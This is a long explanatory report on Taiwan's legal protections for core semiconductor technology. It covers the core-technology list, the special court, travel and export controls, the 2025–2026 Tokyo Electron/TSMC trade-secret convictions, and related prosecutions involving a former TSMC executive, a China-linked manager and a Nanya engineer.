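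Lee and Li's *The Executive Yuan Publishes Amendment to the List* translates the manufacturing entry in full. The entry includes the "key gas, chemical, and equipment technologies" for these nodes, so the list can cover a resist formula or a toolmaker's design as well as a foundry's recipe. A TSMC engineer who leaks a supplier's secret could therefore commit the same crime as one who leaks one of TSMC's own.

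The 14 nm threshold resembles the American one, but Taiwan's wording may leave a gap. US rules cover TSMC's 16 nm process, whereas Taiwan's entry covers only 14 nm and below. On a literal reading, only the Trade Secrets Act protects a 16 nm recipe. TSMC already makes 16 nm chips in Nanjing with Taiwan's approval, so the government may have considered that process less sensitive.

In November 2024 the NSTC proposed ten additions to the list and gave the public 14 days to comment, according to Taipei Times (2024). The Executive Yuan adopted them on December 31. The additions included the design of high-performance AI chips, the circuits that connect several small chips in one package, and chips that work at very low temperatures. Three entries covered gallium nitride and silicon carbide, materials used in radar, communications and power equipment. The list now protected chip designers such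 as MediaTek as well as foundries. NSTC chair Wu Cheng-wen said later changes would follow the views of friendly countries such as the United States and Germany.

The list grew to 42 items on February 13, 2026 (Liao, Jen and colleagues, 2026, *Corporate M and A 2026*). By Chang's count, about a quarter of them concern semiconductors. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) reported that the NSTC proposed four additions and six changes in November 2026 and planned to finish its review by the end of the year.

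Even with a longer list, a document about a listed technology is protected only if its contents are secret, so a published paper on 3 nm transistors doesn't qualify. A confidential 28 nm recipe is not on the list, so a thief who takes it to China faces one to ten years in prison under the Trade Secrets Act, rather than the minimum of five years for secrets about listed technologies.

### The special court

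Parliament sent the new cases to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. Chang explains that they go straight to the court's appellate division, skipping the usual first trial. This leaves defendants with one fewer level of appeal. Technical examination officers help the judges understand the evidence, which should be useful when a case depends on whether one etch recipe matches another.

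A trial could also spread the stolen secret further, because lawyers and witnesses have to discuss it. Prosecutors can therefore issue secrecy orders during an investigation. Breaking one in a core-technology case carries up to five years in prison, compared with up to three in an ordinary trade-secret case.

The Taipei Times reported that before the vote, Chiu Hsien-chih, a legislator from the small New Power Party, warned that a dedicated tribunal might conflict with the principle that nobody should choose the judge for a particular case. The act allows courts to set up specialist panels but includes no method for preserving that principle. Assigning cases at random among several trained panels could meet much of the objection.

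### Travel to China

In May 2022 parliament also amended the act that governs relations with mainland China, so some people who work on core technologies now need permission to travel there. The rule applies during government-funded work and for three years afterwards, according to Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations*. A committee that includes the interior and justice ministries and the National Security Bureau decides each application.

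The rule covers only projects that receive more than half their money from public bodies. The regulation on publicly funded projects requires the funding body to review its current, planned and recently finished projects within three months of any change to the list. A panel of at least five people then decides which projects involve core technologies. The funding body gives the immigration agency the names of the project leader and everyone who knows the technical secrets. Travelling without permission carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly $65,000 to $325,000, according to another report in the Taipei Times (2023).

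The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, reported in an April 2026 follow-up that the agencies had registered 241 people by October 2025. People on the register made three requests to visit China that year, and the committee refused them all. The committee appears to treat a very small group strictly. TSMC pays for most of its own research and employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom can visit China without the committee's permission.

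A wider rule would be hard to justify, since many Taiwanese have family or ordinary business on the mainland. It would also do little to stop someone from sending files electronically or meeting a buyer in another country.

### Strategic goods

The National Security Act deals with people who take secrets without permission. It does not stop a company from selling its own know-how, because the owner has authorised the transfer. Taiwan requires permits for investment and technical cooperation in mainland China, and limits which nodes a company may produce there. The Foreign Trade Act covers exports of sensitive goods.

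Exporters need a permit for items on Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities. China's objections keep Taiwan out of most international bodies. Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it bases its list on those of Wassenaar and similar groups. In a March 2025 investigation report, the Control Yuan argued that these lists change too slowly and that Taiwan should add its own controls, as Japan and the Netherlands had done. The Japanese company TIMEWELL reports that Taiwan added 18 items to its list, effective February 2026, including advanced chipmaking equipment, quantum technology and 3D printers.

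Know-how is the largest gap in this system. Mi-yong Kim, a former US export-control official, pointed out at a Taipei forum in June 2024 that the Foreign Trade Act refers only to "commodities". Kim said Taiwan's control list includes technology for making the listed goods, but officials do not review exports of that technology (Focus Taiwan, 2024). An expert consulted by the Control Yuan said the controls covered technology connected with goods but not pure technology or important data. If either is right, a Taiwanese company could send a process recipe to many countries without the kind of licence that Japan or the United States might require.

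The Control Yuan had opened its investigation because of another gap. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants in Shenzhen that appeared to be part of a Huawei supply network. The United States had put one of the three plants on its Entity List in December 2022. The companies replied that they had provided building work, wastewater treatment and chemical supply systems, not chipmaking equipment. That may well be accurate, but a fab also needs these things to run.

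In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries on its own entity list, among about 600 additions from China, Russia, Iran and other countries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export to them. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei nearly five years earlier because of US rules, so the change matters more for Taiwan's many smaller suppliers of materials, parts and plant equipment. These suppliers' Chinese subsidiaries may still be able to do building work with local materials, since the controls cover exports from Taiwan.

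Taiwan's listings came long after the American ones. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) cites a Taiwan-based researcher who wants the government to examine names that the United States listed before 2022, but opposes automatically copying every American decision. Automatic copying would let US officials choose whom Taiwanese companies may supply, without Taiwan reviewing the evidence itself.

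### Too vague or too narrow

An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2021) warned that the government would struggle to define the core technologies covered by the secrecy law and to balance its controls against companies' freedom to do business. Legislator Chang Chi-lu of the Taiwan People's Party raised a similar concern when parliament voted. The published list partly resolved the problem of definition by making clear that 14 nm is covered. But it also includes "key" chemicals and equipment, and a supplier may not know whether its product counts as key.

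The law could also be harsh on engineers who change jobs. The second forbidden act applies to secrets that a person "knows" as well as those they hold, so it can cover settings remembered from a previous job. An engineer who moves from TSMC to a fab in Arizona and reuses a confidential pressure setting could face at least three years in prison. General knowledge of plasma etching would not count as a trade secret, but the law does not clearly separate that knowledge from experience gained on one company's process. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the engineer intended to use the secret abroad, which is easier if the engineer copied files than if they relied on memory.

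The government says the law only increases the punishment for stealing secrets. The NSTC told Focus Taiwan that the list "does not affect enterprises' existing commercial activities and collaborations." Wang Mei-hua, then economy minister, gave the same assurance when the first list appeared. *Taiwan boosts protection of key tech, but says won't affect chipmakers' business* reports that the government had discussed the chip entries with manufacturers. This is reassuring for companies, which need no new licence for their usual business, but less so for an employee deciding whether a remembered number is a secret.

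Some prosecutors and lawyers think the law protects too little. At a conference in September 2023, prosecutor Liu Yi-chun argued that convictions would be difficult because the state must prove both that the information is a trade secret and that it belongs to a core technology. Liu preferred South Korea's approach of protecting the technology itself against unauthorised access and transfer, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The expert who advised the Control Yuan made the same criticism. If TSMC left a 2 nm recipe on an open server, for example, a thief might escape conviction because the company had not taken reasonable measures to protect it, however much the leak harmed Taiwan.

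Separating the two tests would make convictions easier but would also remove a safeguard for engineers, because the trade-secret test keeps widely known information outside the law. A broader offence would need another way to protect people who use skills they learned at work.

The government has twice tried to pass a separate law on sensitive technology. The same expert told the Control Yuan that both bills were too broad and failed after industry objected. Companies that depended on Chinese customers opposed stricter controls, while those competing with Chinese companies wanted more protection. Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, told Kim at the 2024 forum that Taiwanese companies had benefited from limited export controls, which helped explain why the government was reluctant to change them.

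Prosecutors charged 70 people in 34 trade-secret cases in the first ten months of 2025, according to the Control Yuan's follow-up, and the conviction rate was 61.1%. They also charged 70 people under the act on relations with China, which among other things bans Chinese companies from operating in Taiwan without approval. The conviction rate under that act was 100%. The difference supports Liu's concern about evidence, since it is easier to prove that an office is unapproved than that a secret was stolen. It also suggests that prosecuting illegal recruiters may discourage poaching more reliably than prosecuting the engineers they hire.

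Only two cases under the core-technology provisions had reached the courts by October 2025, and the first convictions came later, in the case involving Tokyo Electron.

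## The Tokyo Electron case, 2025 to 2026

The first convictions under Taiwan's core-technology law came in a case with no known connection to China. TSMC engineers let a former colleague who worked for Tokyo Electron photograph files on 2 nm etching. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, supplies TSMC with etchers and coater-developers. The courts had to address two questions that parliament had left vague in 2022: when a secret handed over in Taiwan counts as meant for use abroad, and how much a company must do to avoid a fine for an employee's crime.

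### How the secrets left TSMC

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before he moved to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the Japanese company's subsidiary. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to use its etchers at more steps of the 2 nm process. Before a foundry adopts a machine for mass production, it runs test wafers through the machine and measures the results. The toolmaker normally learns only what the foundry decides to pass on, and the rest of the data would help it see what to fix much better. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, so that Tokyo Electron could evaluate and improve its machines.

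Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, describes two of the meetings, based on a summary of facts that the court released. In August 2023, Chen Li-ming met Wu Ping-chun, a TSMC engineer, in a visitors' meeting room at the company's Hsinchu headquarters. Wu opened a file on the 2 nm process on his work laptop and let Chen Li-ming photograph the screen with a phone. In May 2025, another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file over a remote connection at his home, and Chen Li-ming photographed that too. The engineers opened files they already had access to and didn't send them, so TSMC had no suspicious download or email to find.

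A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database he wanted, so from May 2024 to June 2025 he used an unwitting colleague's account and password, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). He photographed the files himself and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

TSMC caught them through its access records. The legal scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2026), a former official of Taiwan's intellectual property office, describes the system based on press reports. TSMC records who opens a file, when, from where, on which device and for how long. Software looks for odd patterns, such as an employee who is in the building but logs in from outside, or who pages through a document at a steady pace. A steady pace is suspicious because someone photographing a document tends to go through the pages in order, rather than skipping around as people do when reading for work.

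Some of the best-known details of the case are less certain. Newspapers reported in August 2025 that Chen Li-ming had taken more than 400 photographs while he still worked for TSMC, logging in from home for about three minutes at a time to avoid setting off an alarm. They also reported that he later met colleagues at a Starbucks in Hsinchu, where cameras recorded him. The meetings that Domino Theory reports from the court's summary took place at the headquarters and in Ko's home. Prosecutors confirmed that TSMC had noticed abnormal access to confidential files, but TSMC has kept its detection methods secret. Nearly two years passed between the first meeting and TSMC's complaint.

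### Three rounds of charges

TSMC went to prosecutors on July 8, 2025. Investigators carried out searches and interviews from July 25 to 28, and a court allowed them to hold Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko without outside contact. Mochizuki and Wu reported six arrests in all. Tokyo Electron fired an employee of its Taiwanese unit, sent managers to Taiwan and told staff not to discuss the matter.

On August 27 prosecutors charged the three engineers under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. *Ex-TSMC engineers charged with leaking tech secrets* (Hess, 2025) calls the case Taiwan's first national-security indictment for the theft of critical technology. Prosecutors asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. A single offence of this kind carries at most ten years, but Taiwanese courts can combine the terms for several offences into a longer one.

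Prosecutors did not charge a fourth TSMC employee, Liao, who had also given Chen Li-ming information. They found no intent by Liao to have it used abroad, which left only ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors can pursue that crime only if the owner complains, and TSMC chose not to. Chang Chung-hsin presumes that Liao had helped the investigation.

Prosecutors had no firm evidence that Tokyo Electron Taiwan had taken part in the thefts, so on December 2 they charged it with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. They sought a fine of NT$120 million, about $3.9 million at the time (TVBS News, *Taiwan seeks NT$120M fine from Tokyo Electron over breach*, 2025). Later that month the parent company announced that it would replace the subsidiary's chairman, president and vice-president. The parent's executives had already visited TSMC, apparently to make peace, but TSMC does not seem to have been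 satisfied at that stage.

The third round of charges arose after prosecutors checked whether Tokyo Electron Taiwan had done everything possible to prevent the crime, a defence that could spare it a fine. They found that the company's cloud storage still contained TSMC's secrets. Chen Li-ming then helped them identify the source as Chen Wei-chieh, who was still working at TSMC.

On January 5, 2026, prosecutors charged both men and the company over this material. They also charged Lu Yi-yin, an employee of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, with destroying evidence. After learning that TSMC had discovered the thefts, Lu had deleted pictures that Chen Li-ming had uploaded. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that Lu later found that the files had reappeared for unknown reasons and told the company, which told investigators.

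The court identified the secrets in the new charges as part of TSMC's 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nm, which TSMC planned to bring into production in 2028. They were the most sensitive secrets in the case. Several earlier news reports, including Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026), had described the charges as a theft of 14 nm technology, which is more than a decade old. The mistake probably came from the official list, whose entry covers chip manufacturing "at 14 nm and below".

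### The judgment of April 2026

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court closed the trial on March 26 and convicted all five people and the company on April 27.

| Defendant | Prosecutors sought | Court imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 14 years on the August charges, and a further term, with a reduction, on the January charge | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | A heavy sentence, probably about 8 years | 6 years |
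| Wu Ping-chun | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Probably about 1 year | 10 months, suspended for three years |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Fines of NT$120 million and NT$25 million | NT$150 million, suspended for three years |

The estimates for Chen Wei-chieh and Lu come from TaiwanPlus' *Prosecutors Bring New Charges in Ongoing TSMC Trade Secrets Theft Case*, which gave a range of one to eight years in prison for the three January defendants. The top of that range most likely applied to Chen Wei-chieh, because prosecutors had asked the court to be severe with him and lenient with Chen Li-ming on that charge.

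Chen Li-ming received the longest sentence because he had committed five offences. He photographed files on four occasions and received Chen Wei-chieh's pictures on a fifth. According to Newsday, the judge said Chen Li-ming's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", but that he had endangered the competitiveness and economic security of Taiwan and its chip industry. The court reduced his sentence because he named Chen Wei-chieh.

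Wu and Ko received much lighter sentences than prosecutors had sought. Both confessed during the investigation and at trial, and both obtained written forgiveness from TSMC. Wu's three years is the minimum for a core-technology offence involving use abroad. Ko's two years is below that minimum, so the court must have applied one of the reductions the law allows. It said he had contributed significantly to establishing the facts. Taiwanese courts can suspend a two-year sentence, but the court did not suspend Ko's.

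Chen Wei-chieh admitted the "objective facts" but not a crime against national security, and TSMC did not forgive him. In its detention ruling of March 2026, the court added that he changed his phone and had his work laptop scrapped after learning that Chen Li-ming was under investigation. The court also stressed the importance of what he had taken, calling the 14-angstrom process the key to keeping TSMC's lead as the industry moves from nanometres to angstroms. Ko, who gave away a 2 nm secret and cooperated, received a third of Chen Wei-chieh's sentence.

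TSMC therefore had a good deal of influence over the outcome, even though it could not have withdrawn the main charges. Taiwanese companies had asked the government to make every trade-secret crime depend on a complaint from the owner, so that they could spare junior employees who testified against the organisers. The government refused because it wanted to protect the national interest as well as the owner's. In this case TSMC could spare only Liao outright, but it could forgive the others, and the court treated forgiveness as a reason for a shorter sentence. Giving weight to forgiveness rewards confession and may bring out the truth sooner, but an engineer whose employer refuses to forgive may serve years longer for similar conduct.

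### Why a Japanese supplier came under the Act

Taiwan's politicians had argued for these laws mainly by citing China, but the National Security Act makes no exception for friendly countries. Prosecutors had to work out which of its offences applied to a private Japanese company.

Prosecutors first needed to show that the files were trade secrets. The only doubtful point was whether TSMC had taken reasonable measures to protect them. The access records that exposed the photography were also evidence that TSMC guarded its files. The borrowed password was a weak point in that protection, but almost no company could prevent every misuse of a colleague's account.

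The secrets also had to belong to a listed core technology. Both the 2 nm and 14-angstrom processes fall under item 19, which covers advanced chip manufacturing. The court had a written reply from the economy ministry about the listed technologies.

The national-security offences took effect only in December 2023, four months after Wu first met Chen Li-ming, so that meeting could not itself be a national-security crime. This may be one reason prosecutors also relied on the Trade Secrets Act. Domino Theory reports that the court convicted Wu on national-security charges, which would have to concern something he did later.

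Prosecutors used the lesser offence, in the second paragraph of Article 8, which requires only an intention to use the secret abroad. The more serious offence, acting for a foreign state or an organisation it controls, did not fit because Tokyo Electron is a listed company with private shareholders, and prosecutors did not allege that the Japanese government controlled it or had sent Chen Li-ming. The court's March ruling cites the second paragraph for Chen Wei-chieh and describes his alleged crime as copying a core-technology secret without authorisation and then leaking it.

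The intention to use the secrets abroad was not easy to establish, because Chen Li-ming worked in Taiwan, took his photographs there and hoped to sell machines for TSMC's fabs there. If he had worked for a Taiwanese toolmaker that developed its etchers in Hsinchu, the same photographs would probably have led only to charges under the Trade Secrets Act. But his employer was a subsidiary of a Japanese company, and the photographs were meant to improve the parent's machines. Domino Theory calls the company's foreign base crucial to the prosecution.

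Tokyo Electron Taiwan's foreign ownership mattered in this case as evidence of where the information would end up, but the offence does not require it. A Taiwanese company could commit the offence by sending a recipe to a fab overseas, and an employee of a foreign company could take a secret purely for use in Taiwan without committing it. TSMC gave further evidence of the destination when it told the court that the secrets had not gone beyond Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent, which implies that at least some of them had reached the parent.

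The law also requires prosecutors to prove this intention separately for each defendant. Liao and Chen Wei-chieh both gave TSMC information to the same man at the same company. Prosecutors dropped the case against Liao because they found no intention to use the information abroad, while Chen Wei-chieh was sentenced to six years. The two may have shared different material, and prosecutors may have had messages that proved what Chen Wei-chieh knew. Even so, the difference shows that the outcome can depend heavily on what an engineer understood about the recipient's business. After these convictions, a TSMC engineer cannot safely assume that giving a secret to a foreign company's local office will be treated as a domestic matter.

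### Whether TSMC was harmed

TSMC also told the court that Tokyo Electron was its supplier and not a competitor, which could be read as helping the defence. Tokyo Electron cannot use a 2 nm recipe to take orders for chips, and TSMC would have been the first to benefit from a better etcher. On this view, Chen Li-ming cheated in competing for sales, and a ten-year sentence for a threat to the nation is out of proportion.

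The court relied on the risk that the secrets would spread further. That risk is real because Tokyo Electron also supplies Samsung and Intel, TSMC's only rivals at 2 nm. For example, TSMC's engineers might spend months finding a combination of pressure and gas flow that keeps a certain hole straight. A toolmaker that learned the settings could include them in the starting recipe it delivers with its next machine, and a rival would benefit without knowing where they came from. A secret leaked to a supplier can therefore spread further than one leaked to a competing foundry, which would keep it to itself.

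There is no evidence that the secrets were leaked to a third party. Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no sign of such a leak, and TSMC told the court much the same. Prosecutors did not have to prove a leak to a rival, because the Act covers technologies whose loss would seriously damage Taiwan and does not require proof that a particular theft did so. The absence of such a leak is still a good argument for leniency, but prosecutors did not seem to accept it, at least when they first proposed sentences. They sought seven years for Ko, the same term they requested in July 2026 for a former TSMC manager accused of trying to leak secrets to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026).

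### The company's liability

Tokyo Electron Taiwan is the first company convicted under the core-technology provisions. These provisions make the employee liable for the theft and the company liable for poor supervision. The court can punish the company only if the employee committed the crime, and only with a fine. If prosecutors had been able to prove that managers ordered or joined in the theft, they could have charged those managers as accomplices.

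The company had internal rules that warned staff against misusing other people's secrets, but prosecutors found no evidence of specific measures to enforce them. The risk was easy to foresee, because Tokyo Electron Taiwan had hired an engineer from its most important customer and assigned him to sell machines to that customer. It could have asked him which files he still had, restricted his work on TSMC bids for a time, or questioned how a salesman knew the results of confidential tests. The TSMC files were still in its cloud storage months after the arrests, though Lu's attempt to delete them may have made them harder to find.

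The court found that Tokyo Electron's supervision had been inadequate. It did not find that the company had organised the theft, a point Tokyo Electron emphasised in its response. A newsletter from the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO (2026) describes a similar ruling in another trade-secret case. An employee had used someone else's secrets in an internal presentation, and the court found that the company had not done its utmost to prevent this because it had taken none of the necessary measures. The two cases suggest that courts will expect a company to look for stolen material in its own offices, as well as tell employees not to bring any.

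Business groups wanted a much narrower rule. Chang Chung-hsin describes a proposal from 16 legislators that would have required prosecutors to show that a company knew about the misuse, tolerated it or meant to exploit it, and profited. Parliament did not adopt this test, under which Tokyo Electron Taiwan would probably have escaped conviction, since prosecutors had no positive evidence that it took part. The existing rule gives companies a stronger reason to check what new employees bring with them, but companies can't be sure which checks a court will consider sufficient.

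The court fined the company NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), slightly more than the NT$145 million that prosecutors had sought in total. The maximum for one offence is normally NT$50 million, so the amount reflects several counts. The court suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC, the victim, and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year, so the company still pays the full amount. The sentence lapses if the company keeps to the terms for three years. Lawyers in Taiwan had disagreed about whether a court could suspend a company's sentence.

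The court attributed this leniency to the company's cooperation after the thefts came to light, the preventive measures it had since adopted and the settlement it and its parent had reached with TSMC. According to the Taipei Times, Tokyo Electron had said that the affair had no effect on its results. The money was never likely to hurt Tokyo Electron, but losing TSMC's confidence could have cost it far more.

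### Rapidus and the question of trust

The first reports of the arrests prompted speculation that someone in Japan had ordered the thefts. Prosecutors had not yet disclosed a motive. Japan was also spending heavily on Rapidus, a new company that planned to make 2 nm chips and needed the kind of know-how that TSMC had lost. Tetsuro Higashi, the founding chairman of Rapidus, had previously run Tokyo Electron. Mochizuki and Wu wrote that the arrests raised the question of a link to Japan's chipmaking ambitions, and that Tokyo Electron had to manage the consequences with the Japanese and Taiwanese governments.

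The speculation rested on motive and personal connections, and the later evidence points against it. Prosecutors and the court described a salesman trying to win orders from TSMC. TSMC, which had the strongest reason to pursue a leak to a future competitor, told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron. TSMC had settled with Tokyo Electron by then and may have wanted to calm things down, but it is unlikely to have ignored signs that its newest process had reached another foundry.

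Industry veterans had doubted from the start that Tokyo Electron would deliberately steal from TSMC. Atsushi Osanai, a professor at Waseda University, said it was hard to imagine the company risking its most important customer. His reasoning applies to senior managers, who would have had to answer for losing TSMC's business. A salesman whose results depended on the next order had different incentives, and the company's controls should have allowed for that.

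TSMC responded to the judgment by repeating that it has "zero tolerance" for leaks of its trade secrets. It had earlier promised to strengthen its internal controls. Tokyo Electron said it took the finding about supervision very seriously and would improve how it manages information across the group.

Neither company could easily have ended the relationship. TSMC can buy etchers from Lam Research or Applied Materials for many steps, but no other supplier could provide enough coater-developers to replace Tokyo Electron's. Tokyo Electron depends just as much on early knowledge of TSMC's plans. The settlement suggests that both wanted to keep working together.

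Engineers at TSMC and its suppliers will probably work together more cautiously. Bruyas concludes that the sentences end informal information-sharing in the industry. That may be too strong, since engineers who solve problems together will always talk. But the Act also punishes a TSMC employee who deliberately shows a supplier more data on an etching step than they are authorized to, if the aim is to have it used abroad. Engineers on both sides now have good reason to get written approval before sharing a measurement, and to leave out anything they are unsure about. Each approval takes time, and a toolmaker that sees less data will need more trial wafers to get a new machine working. Stricter protection of TSMC's secrets may therefore slow the joint work through which it develops its know-how.

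### The appeals

Wu and Ko accepted their sentences. Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed both appeals on July 30, 2026, a little over a year after TSMC's complaint. The court found no error in the lower court's account of the facts or application of the law, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The decision upheld the conviction of an engineer who had sent secrets to a contact at a Japanese company's Taiwanese office and denied any crime against national security. The two Chens, already in custody, went to prison to serve the rest of their terms. Lu's appeal was still pending.

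## Other prosecutions over chip secrets, 2025 to 2026

The engineers in the Tokyo Electron case gave TSMC's secrets to a supplier, and two of them are serving sentences of ten and six years. TSMC's next dispute was with a former executive who had joined a direct competitor. Taiwanese prosecutors also charged a former TSMC manager over a planned company in China. They charged an engineer at a memory chipmaker as well, who allegedly wanted a job in China.

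### The executive who joined Intel

Lo Wei-jen, who once led TSMC's research and development, joined the company as a vice-president in 2004 and retired as a senior vice-president on July 27, 2025. He became an executive vice-president at Intel almost immediately, according to Chen (2025), in *TSMC formally sues ex-SVP over alleged transfer of secrets to Intel*. TSMC said it had moved him to a strategy role in March 2024, but that he kept asking its researchers for information about processes still in development. It also said he told its general counsel before he left that he was going to an academic institution.

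TSMC sued Lo in Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that the suit relied on a non-compete agreement he had signed. TSMC also cited his employment contract and the Trade Secrets Act. Capital Brief's *Ex-TSMC exec's homes raided as Intel dispute escalates* quotes TSMC's claim of a "high probability" that Lo was using its secrets or passing them to Intel.

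This is a claim about risk, which may be enough in a civil case because the Trade Secrets Act lets an owner ask a court to prevent a likely leak as well as stop an actual one. The non-compete claim requires even less evidence about secrets, because working for Intel could itself break the agreement. Taiwan's labour law limits non-competes to two years and requires the employer to pay reasonable compensation, though a court might not apply those protections to someone as senior as Lo.

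The criminal investigation became public within days. Investigators searched Lo's homes in Taipei and Hsinchu on November 26 and took computers and USB drives. Prosecutors said they suspected him of violating the National Security Act, and a court let them seize his shares and real estate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taiwan raids former TSMC exec's home in trade secrets probe* (2025). The seizure could be important if Lo stays in the United States, because it has no extradition treaty with Taiwan.

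Intel rejected the allegations and said it bans employees from bringing in other companies' confidential information. Its denial, quoted in The Star's *Taiwan raids former TSMC exec's home in trade secrets probe* (2025), begins "Based on everything we know", which leaves open the possibility that Lo kept such information at home without telling Intel.

A December newspaper report was more damaging to Lo but relied on anonymous sources. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced-Node Materials Reportedly Found at Lo's Residence Amid Controversial Intel Hire* (2025) summarises a Liberty Times story in which industry sources said investigators had seized several boxes of material from his home. The boxes reportedly held much confidential information about processes TSMC was still developing. Even if that is true, a research chief may have had good reasons to take papers home. Prosecutors would need to show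 that he copied or kept them without permission and intended to use them abroad.

Prosecutors would probably have to rely on the lesser national-security offence, unless they could show that a foreign state effectively controls Intel. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, but without a board seat, which falls well short of control.

Chuang reports in *Former TSMC executive under investigation for leaking core chip technology* that the judicial authorities have opened a formal investigation into Lo. By July 2026, Taiwan's economy ministry had confirmed the suspension of the honorary fellowship Lo had received in September 2025 at the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed laboratory. The institute had also removed his page from its website, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. No indictment had been reported by then,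 nearly eight months after the searches. By contrast, prosecutors charged the first Tokyo Electron defendants seven weeks after TSMC's complaint. Those engineers had confessed to letting an outsider photograph their screens. Nobody has publicly described a similar handover by Lo.

### The first case linked to China

On July 20, 2026, prosecutors charged Chen Chih-chien, a former deputy manager at TSMC, with copying secrets for use in China. They called it Taiwan's first case of an attempt to take core-technology secrets to China.

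Reports differ on how many people prosecutors charged. Chen (2026) reports four in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. The prosecutors' statement, as reported by 謝 (2026) in *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*, names only one defendant. Investigators had questioned three people and sought information from a fourth, which may explain the higher figure. The other suspect, Ding Xiaohu, died during the investigation, so prosecutors dropped the case against him.

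Ding held a Hong Kong passport and often visited Taiwan, supposedly for business or tourism. Prosecutors say he was recruiting agents and gathering information about core technologies for a Chinese military office in Nanning. One of his recruits introduced him to Chen Chih-chien.

According to the indictment, the two men planned between May 2023 and February 2024 to set up the China Semiconductor Materials Analysis Company. Chen Chih-chien drew up a proposal called the Blue Sea Project for a chipmaking base in China, and the company was to recruit engineers from Taiwan.

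Materials-analysis companies slice up samples, examine them under electron microscopes and work out why a circuit failed. Chinese fabs trying to raise their yields need that help. A laboratory staffed by former TSMC engineers could also recognise faults that its customers had not seen.

Ding had found Chinese investors and technical experts, and Chen Chih-chien wanted to convince them that he knew enough about chipmaking. Prosecutors say he copied 21 TSMC documents without permission and took them home to study. TSMC noticed something unusual and investigated. Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* reports that the company recovered all the documents before anyone could use them in China.

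The case therefore tests how early the law can intervene. Copying a core-technology secret with the intention of using it in China is a crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that a Chinese company received a recipe. The defence could argue that Chen Chih-chien was only preparing for something like a job interview. That might help him if he planned to demonstrate general expertise, but much less if he intended to build the company's services on TSMC's results.

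The planning allegedly began about seven months before the national-security offences took effect, so prosecutors would need to prove a later act to convict him of one of those offences. The 21 documents also include ordinary trade secrets, which the National Security Act does not cover.

Prosecutors asked for seven years in prison. They described the crime as copying secrets with intent to use them in China, which matches the lesser offence they used in the Tokyo Electron case. For the more serious offence, they would have to prove that Chen Chih-chien knowingly acted for the Chinese military. Ding's alleged orders from Nanning do not prove that Chen Chih-chien knew about them, and Ding can no longer testify.

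Investigators had come across the plan while reviewing evidence from a separate spying case against Ding. They searched five places on May 28, 2026, more than two years after the period the indictment covers. On July 22 the court ordered Chen Chih-chien held for another three months without outside contact, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported. No verdict has been reported since.

### Engineers with phones

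The next case involved Nanya Technology, Taiwan's largest DRAM maker. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that prosecutors in New Taipei charged a former senior engineer on August 10. They say the engineer secretly filmed confidential information to get a high-paying job in China.

A district office brought the case against the Nanya engineer, which suggests that the charges are under the Trade Secrets Act, since the High Prosecutors' Office handled the TSMC cases under the National Security Act. DRAM makers name their process generations differently from foundries, so it may be hard to show that a particular DRAM process meets the 14 nm limit on Taiwan's list.

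Courts can be much more lenient when the national-security law does not apply. In September 2026, SETN reported the case of a former TSMC engineer surnamed Li who, shortly before leaving the company in 2024, connected to its server from a work computer and photographed secret process files with a phone. Li confessed and had no criminal record. The court suspended Li's sentence for two years, ordered Li to pay NT$300,000 (roughly $10,000) to the treasury and attached non-compete conditions.

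Ko Yi-ping, in the Tokyo Electron case, had also opened a file over a remote connection and confessed when investigators found out, but he received an unsuspended two-year sentence. The obvious difference is that Ko let a toolmaker's employee photograph the file. An engineer who copies files out of habit or for a future job may not realise how much the sentence depends on who will receive the copies.

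In October 2026 prosecutors charged ten people over restricted chips resold to Hong Kong. Because that case concerned goods, the evidence could include orders, payments and shipping records. The buyers gained only the chips, whereas a buyer of process secrets could use them to make more chips for years. But proving a sale of secrets means establishing what was secret and what the seller intended.

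### How other countries punish these crimes

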